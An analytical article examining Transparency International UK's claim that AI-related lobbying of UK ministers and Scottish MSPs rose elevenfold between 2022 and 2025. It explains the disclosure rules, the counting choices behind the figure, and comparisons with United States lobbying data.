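# Transparency International UK's finding that AI lobbying of ministers rose elevenfold

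## How lobbying is recorded in Westminster and Holyrood

Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022*, published on 12 November 2026, uses official records to measure AI-related lobbying in Westminster and Holyrood, the seats of the UK and Scottish Parliaments. Such lobbying grew elevenfold, from 42 engagements with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025.

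Transparency International UK (TI-UK) is the British chapter of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation with more than 100 chapters. It investigates corruption risks, designs tools to counter them and campaigns for changes in the law. It describes itself as independent and non-political, but it has a position on how lobbying should be regulated. In *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government*, its April 2026 submission to the Ethics and Integrity Commission (EIC), the UK's standards body, TI-UK asked for a statutory register covering all lobbyists.

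TI-UK also runs OpenAccess, a website where anyone can search UK ministers' declared meetings. Departments publish these meetings in separate quarterly files, and the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that no single platform brings together lobbying data on ministers and members of parliament. Without a database, anyone following one company across government would have to download every department's files, clean them and split each list of attendees into separate names.

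Lobbying, in the ordinary sense, is communication meant to influence a decision of government or parliament. Consultant lobbyists do this for paying clients, often from a public affairs agency. In-house lobbyists, such as an AI company's head of policy or a trade union's political officer, do it for their employer.

Lobbyists approach several kinds of office-holder. UK ministers hold political office and run the UK government's departments. Scottish ministers do the same in the devolved Scottish Government, which controls planning in Scotland and so has a large say over where data centres go. Most members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs) are not ministers. Special advisers are political appointees who advise ministers while holding civil service posts. A permanent secretary is the career official at the head of a department.

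Contacts between these people leave traces in three official records, and each record has its own rules about who must report what.

### The UK government's lists of meetings

UK departments publish "transparency releases", which list the meetings that ministers and top officials hold with outside organisations. No statute requires this. The commitment to publish ministers' external meetings every quarter is in the UK government's *Ministerial Code* (2025), the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers. The prime minister has the final say on whether a minister has broken those rules.

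Civil servants compile the records of ministers' meetings. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance for departments, *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025), a minister's private office (the officials who run the minister's working day) should keep a running list of meetings. The senior private secretary clears a draft, a Cabinet Office team reviews it, and either the minister or the senior private secretary clears the final version. The department then publishes it on a date chosen by the prime minister's office. The permanent secretary is accountable for the quality and punctuality of the data, and the minister for its accuracy. The guidance gives the outside organisations that ministers meet no role in this process.

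Departments list ministers' official meetings with organisations and individuals outside government. In doubtful cases, officials can consider whether the minister discussed government business or policy and whether the meeting used government resources. Formal video meetings count, but a phone call counts only if it replaces an official meeting or takes the form of one. Visits, speeches, conferences and receptions do not count automatically, but they do if the minister took away views on government business from a substantial discussion. Departments leave out constituency meetings, most meetings at party conferences, meetings about services under contract to the department, and anything that freedom of information law would exempt. They also normally leave out meetings with other government bodies, but they include those with councils, schools and NHS providers. A minister's meeting about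 diagnostic software would therefore normally be listed whether it was with a hospital trust or the software's maker.

Each entry has four fields: the minister, the date, the organisation and the purpose. Officials name the organisation but not its representative, unless that person is a senior media figure. They may use a collective name for a big roundtable if listing everyone is impractical. The purpose field should state the main topics and any policy affected, and avoid labels like "introductory meeting". But TI-UK found that "introductory meeting" was still among the most common descriptions in 2025, and that the average purpose field in the second half of that year was 11 words long, down from 13 in the comparable data for 2024. Researchers usually have only this description to judge whether a meeting concerned AI.

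Departments have three months from the end of a quarter to publish that quarter's meetings, so a meeting held on 1 January can remain unpublished until the end of June. TI-UK says departments published the data for all four quarters of 2025 on time. The UK data in its November 2026 analysis run to late June 2026, the end of the last quarter due for publication by then.

Departments also publish senior civil servants' meetings with outside organisations, on the same timetable. The Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials’ business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024) applies this requirement to permanent secretaries, directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors responsible for the government's major projects. Departments publish special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, but no general list of their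 outside meetings. TI-UK's headline figures cover ministers and MSPs, so they exclude meetings that officials or advisers held without a minister.

### The UK register of consultant lobbyists

The second record, unlike the first, is required by statute. Under the UK Parliament's *Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014*, nobody has been allowed to carry on the business of consultant lobbying since April 2015 without being on a public register. An independent Registrar keeps the register and can impose civil penalties, which go up to £7,500 according to the OECD. The Registrar carried out eight investigations in 2024.

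A firm or individual has to register if they communicate personally with a minister or permanent secretary about government business, do so in the course of a business and for payment on behalf of someone else, and are registered for VAT. In practice, the VAT test exempts the smallest traders. Some representative bodies are also exempt, as is lobbying that is incidental to other work. The definition excludes employees who lobby for their own employer, so an AI company's head of policy could meet a minister every week without having to register. An agency that wrote to the minister to set up a single meeting for the same company would have to name the company as a client.

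The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025) covers a wide range of contacts, including emails, phone calls, text messages on any platform and chance conversations at a social event. It does not matter who started the exchange. If a minister rings a lobbyist, the minister's call is not registrable, but a reply that puts a client's case is. However, a letter that a consultant drafts and the client sends is not registrable if the consultant has no visible part in sending it.

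The range of office-holders covered is narrow by comparison. It includes ministers, permanent secretaries and a few equivalents, such as the Cabinet Secretary and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Messages to special advisers or to a department at large do not count.

Within two weeks of the end of each quarter, a registered lobbyist must name the clients for whom it lobbied or took payment to lobby. The 2014 Act does not require it to give the date, the minister or the subject. The register might show that an AI company paid an agency to lobby in the spring of 2025, but not whether the agency talked about AI, tax or visas. These returns cannot be used to count AI-related lobbying, so the departments' releases are the usable record for UK ministers.

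### The Scottish lobbying register

Lobbyists must disclose much more at Holyrood than at Westminster. The Scottish Parliament's *Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016*, which came into force on 12 March 2018, covers consultants and in-house staff alike. Anyone who engages in "regulated lobbying" must register and report it. If an employee does the lobbying, the employer registers.

For every instance the lobbyist must give:

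- the person lobbied, with the date and place
- the meeting, event or other circumstances
- the individual who did the lobbying, and on whose behalf
- the purpose.

*The Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016*, a briefing from the Scottish Parliament's research service (Bosse, 2026), reports that the register held details of more than 1,700 individuals and organisations and over 54,000 returns by 16 July 2026. The entries are also much fuller than their UK counterparts. TI-UK put the average submission in the second half of 2025 at 118 words, about ten times the length of the purpose field in a UK release. Word count is a crude measure, as TI-UK concedes, but the longer Scottish entries give more information to anyone sorting them by subject or by the lobbyist's view.

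In Scotland, regulated lobbying covers only speech (including sign language) about the business of the Scottish Government or Parliament, either in person or over equipment meant to let both sides see and hear each other. Emails, letters, social media messages and ordinary phone calls are not covered. Text messages are also excluded, whoever sends them, whereas the UK register covers a consultant's text message to a minister.

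Holyrood records lobbying of a wider range of people than Westminster does, including Scottish ministers, special advisers, the permanent secretary and every MSP. Neither UK record captures an AI company's conversations with an MP who holds no government post. A count that adds MSPs to ministers therefore measures access to the whole legislature in Scotland but only to the government in the UK.

A schedule to the Act exempts many kinds of contact. Bosse lists several, including people raising issues on their own behalf, contact with one's local MSP, unpaid lobbying, lobbying by some small organisations, journalism, and formal proceedings of the Parliament. Replies to a minister's or MSP's request for facts or views are also exempt. The exemptions for unpaid people and small organisations spare volunteers some paperwork, but they also mean that a residents' group opposing a data centre may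 meet an MSP without the meeting being registered.

A newcomer must report its first instance of lobbying within 30 days. After that it files a return every six months, counted from its own starting date, with two weeks' grace. Entries for any given month therefore appear gradually over the following half-year. New parliamentary guidance in 2026 complicates comparison further by allowing lobbyists to report certain multiple interactions in a single return, so the same amount of lobbying could produce fewer returns than it did in 2025.

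The clerk of the Scottish Parliament monitors compliance, and the Ethical Standards Commissioner investigates complaints. Parliament can censure offenders, and some failures to comply are crimes.

### A meeting is not always lobbying

The UK releases are compiled by the government being lobbied, and they list outside meetings regardless of who asked for them. The Scottish entries are written by the lobbyists and describe acts of lobbying, which under the parliamentary guidance means communications used to inform or influence decisions on behalf of the organisation they work for.

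If a UK minister invites a software company, a teaching union and a university to advise on AI in schools, the department should publish the meeting and name all three, even though none of them asked for it. If the minister were Scottish, guests who came only to give the views requested of them could rely on the exemption and report nothing. But a company's lobbyist who argues for a data centre to a Scottish minister at a reception has to report the conversation, whereas a UK minister's officials would have to judge whether such a brief exchange counted as a meeting.

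"Lobbying" therefore describes the Scottish entries closely but the UK meetings only loosely. None of the four fields in a UK release shows who proposed the meeting or whether the visitor wanted anything. The *Ministerial Code* treats such meetings as an ordinary part of making policy, in which ministers "consider a wide range of views". An invited company can still press its interests, and a campaigner would add that whom a government invites matters as much as who asks for a meeting. The releases are worth studying for that reason, but a meeting listed in them was not necessarily an approach by a lobbyist.

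### Governments and AI policy, 2022 to 2026

The governing party changed during the years TI-UK compared, and the amount of government business concerning AI grew rapidly.

- **2022:** The Conservatives had three prime ministers in one year: Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and, from October, Rishi Sunak. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.
- **February 2023:** Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took over AI policy from older departments.
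- **March 2023:** The government proposed, in a white paper, to leave the regulation of AI to existing regulators.
- **November 2023:** Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.
- **July 2024:** Labour won the general election and Keir Starmer became prime minister.
- **January 2025:** Starmer's government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan and announced AI Growth Zones, areas it would designate for large AI data centres.
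- **October 2025:** The EIC replaced the Committee on Standards in Public Life.
- **July 2026:** Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister.

Lobbying had become a political problem by then. In *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*, Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government, a think tank, traces the beginning of the end of Starmer's premiership to the scandal over Peter Mandelson, the Labour peer whom Starmer had made ambassador to Washington. At the height of the scandal, Durrant writes, Starmer asked the EIC to examine the rules on lobbying and on jobs after government. The commission's report was ready when Burnham took office. The UK meetings in TI-UK's analysis end in late June 2026, so all of them took place under his predecessors.

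## What was counted and how the elevenfold figure is reached

For its November 2026 analysis, Transparency International UK (TI-UK) looked for contacts about AI in departments' lists of ministers' meetings and in the entries that lobbyists file in Scotland. It counted 42 in 2022 and "almost 500" in 2025. Both totals depend on how officials and lobbyists described each contact, and on which descriptions TI-UK took to be about AI.

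The search covered meetings since 2012. TI-UK's OpenAccess database goes back that far for UK ministers, and mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) reports that it held almost 90,000 of their meetings by February 2023. MySociety, a charity that runs a website for freedom of information requests, credits the University of Oxford with collecting and processing much of the data and TI-UK with standardising it. The Scottish register opened only in March 2018, so the search could find only UK meetings for the first six years. This does not affect the elevenfold figure, because both records existed in 2022 and 2025.

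Late publication does not explain the difference between those two years either. UK departments had published all their 2025 meetings by the end of March 2026, and the last Scottish returns for 2025 were due by mid-July. The figures for 2026 are less complete because the UK data stop in late June.

TI-UK found that the UK meetings were concentrated in four departments: Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT); Business and Trade; Culture, Media and Sport; and the Treasury. Only the Treasury existed in its present form in 2022. The meeting files DSIT lists on the government's open data site begin with April to June 2023, and DSIT refers readers to the old business department, BEIS, for earlier data on senior officials. To find which departments' AI meetings had grown fastest, a researcher would therefore have to decide which parts of the old departments to compare with the new ones.

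In DSIT's list for October to December 2025, 75 rows mention AI in the purpose field, and 62 of them belong to one junior minister, Kanishka Narayan (DSIT, 2026). The 75 rows exceed the number of AI entries TI-UK found for all UK ministers, Scottish ministers and MSPs combined in 2022, although TI-UK may not have counted by rows.

### The arithmetic of the rise and the projection

A total of "almost 500" is between eleven and twelve times the 2022 figure of 42 (462 and 504), so TI-UK has rounded down. A total of 490, for example, would be 11.7 times the 2022 figure. If growth was even over the three years, the total grew about 2.2- or 2.3-fold each year, but the figures for the first and last years aren't enough to tell whether it rose that steadily.

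The count went from less than one engagement a week to nearly ten. The low starting point makes the multiple sensitive to mistakes in the 2022 figure. If TI-UK had missed ten engagements in 2022, the true multiple would be a little over nine. Missing ten in 2025 would raise it by only about a quarter of a point. The rise would be very large in either case, but the 2022 data do not easily support a figure as exact as "elevenfold".

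TI-UK also projects that, if the current trend holds, AI-related lobbying will have increased fifteenfold "between January 2022 and the end of 2026". Fifteen times 42 is 630. If that is the total for 2026, it is only a quarter to a third above the 2025 total. It is unlikely to be a running total since January 2022, although the wording allows that reading, because 2022 and 2025 alone add up to more than twelve times 42, without counting 2023, 2024 or 2026.

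TI-UK's projection of a fifteenfold rise between 2022 and the end of 2026 is much more cautious than it sounds, because it implies that growth will slow sharply in percentage terms. If the total kept multiplying by 2.2 or 2.3 each year, it would reach about 1,100 in 2026, some 26 times the 2022 figure. TI-UK may not have calculated its projection this way, but steady growth by the same number each year gives a similar result. The count rose by roughly 150 a year between 2022 and 2025, and another 150 would bring it to about 640. A fifteenfold rise would also require the ministers Andy Burnham appointed in July to keep meeting people about AI at a similar rate, and the UK data end before they took office.

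### One roundtable, ten firms

TI-UK uses "engagements" for its total and "meetings" when it describes the search. Neither word makes clear how to count a minister's roundtable with ten firms.

The Cabinet Office's guidance tells departments to list the organisations at a roundtable "in turn", and officials do this in different ways. On 26 November 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, discussed industry's reaction to the Budget with a group of companies and trade bodies. This apparently single discussion fills ten rows in DSIT's list, two of them for the software company Sage. The next day Kendall discussed AI skills with Barclays, BT, Google, Microsoft and others, and officials put all 14 names (Intuit appears twice) in one row.

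The skills meeting counts as one AI-related engagement if each row is counted, or 14 if the attendees are first split into separate rows. TI-UK told the EIC in its submission that matching ministers' meetings with the register of consultant lobbyists means splitting the attendee field to get "one row per attendee". That was a different exercise, so TI-UK may not have counted AI meetings the same way.

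Across DSIT's whole list, the choice matters less than the skills meeting suggests. Splitting every row that mentions AI would raise the count only from 75 to about 90, because most of those rows contain a single name. The gap would be wider in a quarter with more roundtables. Between April and June 2025, ministers held one roundtable on AI and copyright with 15 listed names, nearly all news publishers, and another on AI and the labour market with 11 organisations (DSIT, 2025).

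Splitting the names also introduces errors. Officials separate them with commas in some rows and semicolons in others. One row in the DSIT list has a stray comma in "Amazon Web, Services". The row for the first meeting of the AI Energy Council, a forum for ministers, energy bodies and technology companies, includes "Corporate Communications and Brand", which looks like somebody's team or job title. A program that split these rows at the commas would create organisations that do not exist. The same list dates one of Chris Bryant's meetings to June 2023, when Labour was in opposition, so a program sorting by year would put it under the wrong government.

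Counting rows can also mean counting one meeting twice. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li appears in DSIT's list on 4 November 2025 under both Kendall and Narayan, with the same purpose. Li may have met the two ministers separately or together.

Scottish lobbyists follow different rules again. Each organisation files its own returns, so ten firms that lobbied a minister at one table could produce ten entries. In its guidance, the Scottish Parliament asks for a return for each instance of lobbying, and advises lobbyists who speak to many members individually at an exhibition stand to copy the return for each member. But it also says that when someone gives a speech to a large number of MSPs, the organisation can list them all on one return. Speaking to ten MSPs individually can therefore produce ten times as many returns as giving them all one speech.

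These differences affect the totals more than the multiple. If TI-UK applied one rule throughout, and roundtables made up a similar share of AI meetings in 2022 and 2025, then counting by attendee would raise both years' figures in about the same proportion. The multiple would change if ministers had moved towards large roundtables between those years, or if departments had changed how they listed meetings.

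### Ministers, MSPs and invited guests

TI-UK's headline is about "AI lobbying of ministers", but its count includes ordinary MSPs. It leaves out ordinary MPs because, as Rose Whiffen noted in an earlier TI-UK analysis, the UK's transparency rules do not cover them.

The loose wording of the headline matters little. TI-UK found 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and MSPs since 2022. Even if all of them took place in 2025, and all 42 engagements in 2022 were with UK ministers, UK ministers would still have had nearly 400 AI-related engagements in 2025, about nine times as many as in 2022. Any other split of the Scottish meetings between the years would make the UK multiple higher. The rise was therefore overwhelmingly in engagements with UK ministers, provided that TI-UK used the same unit for the Scottish figure as for the total.

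Calling these meetings "lobbying" is a bigger problem, because some of them were the government's idea. DSIT lists an October 2025 meeting in which the science minister, Patrick Vallance, gathered universities' views for the government's strategy on AI in science. That meeting belongs in any count of AI-related meetings because its entry mentions AI, but the minister was asking for advice. The same list shows that another minister, Liz Lloyd, met Nokia "to encourage further investment in the UK", so she was the one doing the persuading.

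A Scottish minister's guests could have relied on the exemption for requested views, but it covers only the topic of the request, according to the explanatory notes to the Scottish Parliament's Act. If a guest raises another topic, that part of the conversation can count as lobbying. The Parliament's guidance includes model wording for lobbyists to explain that they "instigated this topic".

"Meetings about AI" would therefore be a more accurate label than "AI lobbying" for the UK, which accounts for most of the total. Such meetings are worth counting because invited companies can still press their case, but a rise in them does not show that companies approached ministers eleven times as often.

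### What makes a meeting "AI-related"

TI-UK writes that it "identified every AI-related meeting", but it gives no search terms with that statement. *Generative Influence*, a comparable study by the US consumer group Public Citizen, lists the terms used to search federal lobbying disclosures, which cover artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, and data centers. Another researcher could repeat that search, or leave out driverless cars to see how much the total falls.

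Three invented entries show how much depends on the rule. The table applies three possible tests to each of them.

| Invented entry | Does the purpose mention AI? | Does the purpose mention AI or data centres? | Is the visitor an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity, "to discuss AI safety" | Yes | Yes | No |
| An electricity network company, "to discuss power supply for data centres" | No | Yes | No |
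| An AI company, "to discuss the industrial strategy" | No | No | Yes |

The safety meeting is the easiest to classify. A real example is Narayan's meeting in October 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, to discuss AI safety and online safety. That meeting was plainly about AI, but it was not lobbying by the AI industry. The same is true of several of Kendall's meetings that autumn in the DSIT list, such as those with the Trades Union Congress on AI and the labour market and with Sony Music and Elton John on AI and copyright. If TI-UK searched for AI as a subject, as its phrase suggests, its total includes meetings with many people who want AI companies restrained or made to pay.

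Meetings about power supply are harder to classify. AI has become a major reason for building data centres, and a minister who helps one get a grid connection is helping to supply AI with computing power. But data centres also run banking systems and stream films, so a meeting about their electricity may have nothing to do with AI. TI-UK seems to define AI lobbying broadly, at least in Scotland, where it counted support for "infrastructure – such as data centres –" as one form of advocacy for AI. Adding terms such as "data centres" may not change a total much. Public Citizen found that 90 percent of the AI lobbyists it identified for 2025 had mentioned artificial intelligence or a variant such as "AI". American disclosures are a different kind of document, though, and UK officials who describe a meeting in a dozen words may be more likely to write only "data centres".

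The published record doesn't show whether the meeting about the industrial strategy covered AI. The company might have talked about tax and visas instead. Real entries pose the same difficulty. In May 2025 the DSIT minister Maggie Jones met OpenAI "to discuss support for businesses", according to DSIT, and in December Kendall met Wayve, which develops AI for self-driving cars, to discuss its work across the UK. A search of the purpose field for "AI" would miss both meetings.

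Searching for company names would find those meetings, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell much besides AI. Counting every meeting with them would include discussions of online shopping and office software, while excluding them would omit some of the most important AI meetings in the record. The sensible approach is to read each doubtful entry and judge whether it belongs, but two careful readers could then reach different totals.

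Even a plain search for "AI" needs care. If it ignores capital letters and word boundaries, it will pick up Kendall's meeting with the consumer champion Martin Lewis about telecoms pricing, because "retail" contains those letters. If it accepts only the separate word "AI", it will miss "AIGZ", officials' abbreviation for AI Growth Zone. A simple count also treats a passing mention of AI the same as a meeting devoted to it. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, met the drug company Merck in April 2025 about several problems facing the life sciences, with AI last on the list, and that meeting counts the same as an hour with OpenAI on AI regulation.

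### How short descriptions limit the search

Most of these difficulties arise because the UK entries are so short, averaging 11 words against 118 in Scotland. An official can usually name a topic but not the visitor's position on it. Seventeen of the 75 AI rows in the DSIT list have the same purpose, "To discuss the UK's AI ecosystem". The visitors included the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Greylock, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Perplexity. A search finds all 17 rows, but a reader learns almost nothing about what the visitors wanted. The purpose listed for a meeting between another minister, Ian Murray, and the Information Commissioner is "Not set".

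A keyword search is likely to miss meetings when the descriptions are short. With the long Scottish descriptions, it can pick up irrelevant meetings, since a lobbyist writing 118 words about, say, hospital staffing might mention AI once in passing. But a reader can see the context and leave such an entry out, and 103 entries are few enough to read one by one. The extra length also allowed TI-UK to sort the Scottish meetings by the view the lobbyist put forward.

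Officials may also have described meetings differently in 2022 and 2025. The Cabinet Office issued more detailed guidelines on descriptions in December 2023, as Transparency International UK (2026) recorded in annexes to its evidence for the EIC. If officials then became more specific, the description of a meeting about AI would have been more likely to mention AI in 2025 than in 2022, and some of the rise would come from better labelling. However, TI-UK reported in its April submission that descriptions had not materially improved since a standards report published in 2021. Their average length also fell from 13 words in 2024 to 11 in late 2025, so officials do not seem to have been adding detail. The effect is probably small, but TI-UK's word counts start in 2024 and so cannot rule it out.

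A researcher can ask the department for details of a vague entry under freedom of information law. OpenAccess provides a pre-written request for each meeting, covering the agenda, the attendance list and any notes. mySociety found that the results vary widely. Some departments released useful papers promptly, while others withheld the substance, saying it concerned commercial interests or policymaking. When someone asked about an October 2020 meeting between Matt Hancock, then health secretary, and the data analytics company Palantir, the health department first refused the request and later replied that it held no information about the meeting.

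## Why the count rose between 2022 and 2025

Four things could have raised the count of AI-related engagements from 42 to almost 500. AI companies may have asked for more meetings, or ministers may have invited them more often. AI may have come up in meetings that would have happened anyway. Or ministers may have held more meetings on every subject, or departments may have recorded more of them. Several of these can be true at once, but each would produce different evidence.

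| Explanation | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| AI companies sought more access | New visitors, more spending on lobbyists, requests that come from the companies |
| Government sought out AI companies | Invitations from ministers, and meetings bunched around government plans and consultations |
| AI entered existing meetings | The same visitors, meeting ministers about as often as before, with AI now on the agenda |
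| Ministers held or recorded more meetings of every kind | Similar growth in meetings on other subjects |

If AI was merely added to the agenda of existing meetings, the count could rise elevenfold without any company getting more time with ministers.

### The low starting point

TI-UK's starting year, 2022, was almost over before ChatGPT was released at the end of November and AI became a subject of everyday conversation. AI was still a minor part of government policy, and TI-UK counted only 42 meetings that year. With a base that low, even a moderate number of later meetings produces a large multiple.

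The pandemic is a more extreme case. Transparency International UK's *Understanding Access and Potential Influence in Westminster* (2024) counted at least 540 ministerial meetings in 2020 whose only stated purpose was the impact of Covid-19 or the response to it. The disease was unknown for most of 2019, so a multiple comparing the two years would be enormous or impossible to calculate. It would reflect a new subject, whether or not anyone had lobbied harder. Similarly, OpenAI began lobbying in the US only in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), which cites the Financial Times, so the growth in its lobbying since 2022 can't be expressed as a multiple.

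A later starting year would give a smaller multiple for the same 2025 meetings. If the 2023 total had been 150, for example, a 2025 total of 490 would be a little over three times as high. The increase of about 450 engagements between 2022 and 2025 is more reliable than the multiple because a few missed entries in 2022 would hardly change it.

Still, 2022 is a reasonable baseline for measuring how far ministers' attention has shifted since ChatGPT, because it predates the shift. But the elevenfold rise is a poor guide to how fast AI lobbying is growing now.

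### Measuring AI against all meetings

The count also needs a denominator, which here means the number of ministerial meetings on all subjects. Suppose the figures were as follows (they are invented):

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 10,000 | 15,000 | Up by half |
| AI meetings | 40 | 440 | Elevenfold |
| AI's share of meetings | 0.4% | 2.9% | About sevenfold |

Ministers in this example met everyone more often, so the number of AI meetings would have risen from 40 to 60 even if AI had grown no more important. The general increase in meetings doesn't explain the other 380. The sevenfold rise in AI's share of meetings is a better measure of how much ministers' attention shifted than the elevenfold rise in the number of AI meetings.

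TI-UK doesn't give its headline figure as a share of all ministerial meetings, but the size of its OpenAccess database allows a rough estimate of the total. The database held more than 60,000 meetings in August 2020 (Transparency International UK, 2020) and almost 90,000 in February 2023, according to mySociety, so it grew by about 12,000 meetings a year. Ministers would have had to hold about 130,000 meetings in 2025 for general growth alone to explain an elevenfold rise. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be very wrong for general growth to be the main explanation.

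It is hard to count all the meetings accurately. *Opaque* (McKay and Wozniak, 2020) analysed more than 72,000 reported meetings, well above TI-UK's figure for the same year, and described the government's lists as vague, delayed and scattered across many websites. The lists also contain apparent duplicates. For example, the energy department's release for October to December 2025 has three identical rows for a meeting on 20 October between Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, and the energy services company Petrofac (DESNZ, 2026).

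The best totals for ministers' meetings come from *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025), by the British anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, but they cover only some departments and stop in September 2024. They also show how easily a reorganisation can look like growth. Ministers in BEIS, the old business department, held 31.4 meetings a week between January 2019 and February 2023, when the government closed it. Ministers in the three departments that took over its work held a combined 52.3 a week up to June 2024, an apparent rise of two-thirds. But the new business department had also absorbed the trade department, and DSIT had taken over digital policy from the culture department, so some of the extra meetings would previously have been counted under trade or culture.

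Comparing the months before and after the July 2024 election avoids that problem. The table, based on Spotlight's figures, counts each appearance by an outside organisation or individual at a minister's meeting, so an organisation that attended three meetings counts three times.

| Department | Average per quarter before the election | July to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Trade | About 1,230 | About 470 |
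| Energy Security and Net Zero | About 370 | About 500 |
| Science, Innovation and Technology | About 500 | About 390 |
| Treasury | About 460 | About 450 |

Appearances across the four departments fell by more than a quarter. Meetings rose by about a quarter, but Spotlight's figure for meetings in that period also includes those held by senior officials. Although a summer quarter with newly appointed ministers is a poor guide to 2025, these figures don't look like the start of a general surge that could explain most of the rise in AI meetings.

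Fossil-fuel companies are another useful comparison, since they lobbied ministers heavily long before ChatGPT. *Government met oil and gas representatives every day in 2023, analysis suggests*, in The Independent, reported that the campaign group Global Witness used TI-UK's data to count 330 meetings with oil and gas companies in 2022 and 343 in 2023, a rise of 4 percent. Global Witness used a broad definition that included Octopus Energy, which sells renewable power and strongly disputes the description. The count had been rising steadily for 11 years, according to the Jersey Evening Post, but that steady growth is very different from the elevenfold jump in AI lobbying.

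The fossil-fuel figures also suggest that 2022 was not an unusually quiet year, even though Britain had three prime ministers. This is weak evidence, because the energy crisis may have kept oil and gas meetings up while others fell. After the election, contact between business and the energy department's ministers grew only modestly. Spotlight's data show 345 appearances by businesses of all kinds in July to September 2024, about 6 percent above the earlier quarterly average.

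### The same years in the United States

In the United States, Public Citizen searched federal lobbying disclosures for AI and a few related terms, such as "facial recognition". It found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025. The number of AI lobbyists was 168 percent higher than in 2022.

The number of federal AI lobbyists in the United States stayed close to 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024, and grew another 15 percent in 2025. From 2022 to 2025, the total number of federal lobbyists rose only 8 percent, from 12,663 to 13,699, according to OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in American politics. The growth of the profession therefore explains very little of the American rise, since there would have been about 1,440 AI lobbyists in 2025 if their number had grown at the same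 rate.

AI's spread into existing lobbying probably explains much more of the rise. Public Citizen's total includes anyone who mentioned AI once in a year of work on other subjects. Software and services companies accounted for only about 30 percent of the lobbying by companies, and the rest came from industries such as media, finance, health care and defence. Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 lobbyists who worked on AI, and both had reasons to lobby Congress before ChatGPT. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* that technology lobbyists had probably rebranded themselves as AI lobbyists.

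But some companies did seek more access. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying in the United States, and nearly $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by more than 330 percent in 2025, to $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Rebranding cannot explain these increases, because both were AI companies from the start.

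OpenSecrets also counts clients, the organisations that lobbyists work for. It found that 460 lobbied on AI in 2023, over 190 percent more than in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the number then grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, and describes the method as a search for "AI" and "artificial intelligence".

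The OpenSecrets figures imply fewer than 160 clients in 2022, while Public Citizen, which used a longer list of search terms, found just over 300. Companies had lobbied on driverless cars and data centers before ChatGPT, so a broad search finds more lobbying in the early years, and a higher starting figure tends to produce a smaller multiple. TI-UK's choice of search terms could have affected its multiple in the same way.

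None of these American multiples can be set against the British one. In Public Citizen's data alone, growth between 2022 and 2025 depends heavily on the unit:

| What Public Citizen counted | 2022 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 | 2.7 |
| Clients lobbying on AI | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 | More than 3 |
| Pairings of a lobbyist with a client | 1,672 | 6,110 | 3.7 |
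| Lobbyists who mentioned data centers | 68 | More than 400 | About 6 |

The British figure counts meetings, while the American figures count lobbyists and clients, so they can't be used to conclude that AI lobbying grew four times as fast in Britain as in America. In the American figures, a lobbyist counts once a year, however many officials that person meets. A client also counts once, whether it hires one lobbyist or 91, as the US Chamber of Commerce did. If a company's only lobbyist met ministers once in 2022 and eleven times in 2025, meetings would rise elevenfold while the numbers of lobbyists and clients stayed the same. The number of American AI lobbyists could not have risen elevenfold, because even if every federal lobbyist had worked on AI in 2025, the total would have been only 10.3 times the 2022 figure.

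American AI lobbying was flat until 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, under a government with different policies from Britain's. This suggests a shared cause, most obviously the release of ChatGPT and the debate over regulation that followed, although British decisions may have added to the rise in Britain.

### Companies, ministers and a new subject

The evidence largely rules out general growth and supports each of the other three explanations to some degree. Companies' requests and ministers' invitations are the hardest to separate, because each encourages the other.

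In December 2024, the government opened a consultation on how copyright should apply when developers train AI on creative work. Whiffen found 16 meetings on the subject in the data for Labour's first six months, with visitors including Google, OpenAI and the music company Warner. Whiffen describes departments as "actively consulting" outside organisations, and OpenAI had hired the lobbying firm Global Counsel. Companies had a reason to ask for meetings about a government proposal, and ministers had a reason to hear from them before deciding, so even a full record of who requested each meeting would not fully show who drove them.

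There is plenty of other evidence that the government was an active party. The law firm King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round-up December 2025* (2025) describes a wave of British government partnerships and investment deals with major AI firms. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), the digital rights group Open Rights Group, a critic of the policy, also calls AI adoption a key part of state strategy. Ministers who want investment and new public services from AI companies have to talk to them. The government also made Kanishka Narayan minister for AI. That job involves meetings about AI regardless of who requests them, which helps explain why Narayan dominates the AI entries in DSIT's list for late 2025.

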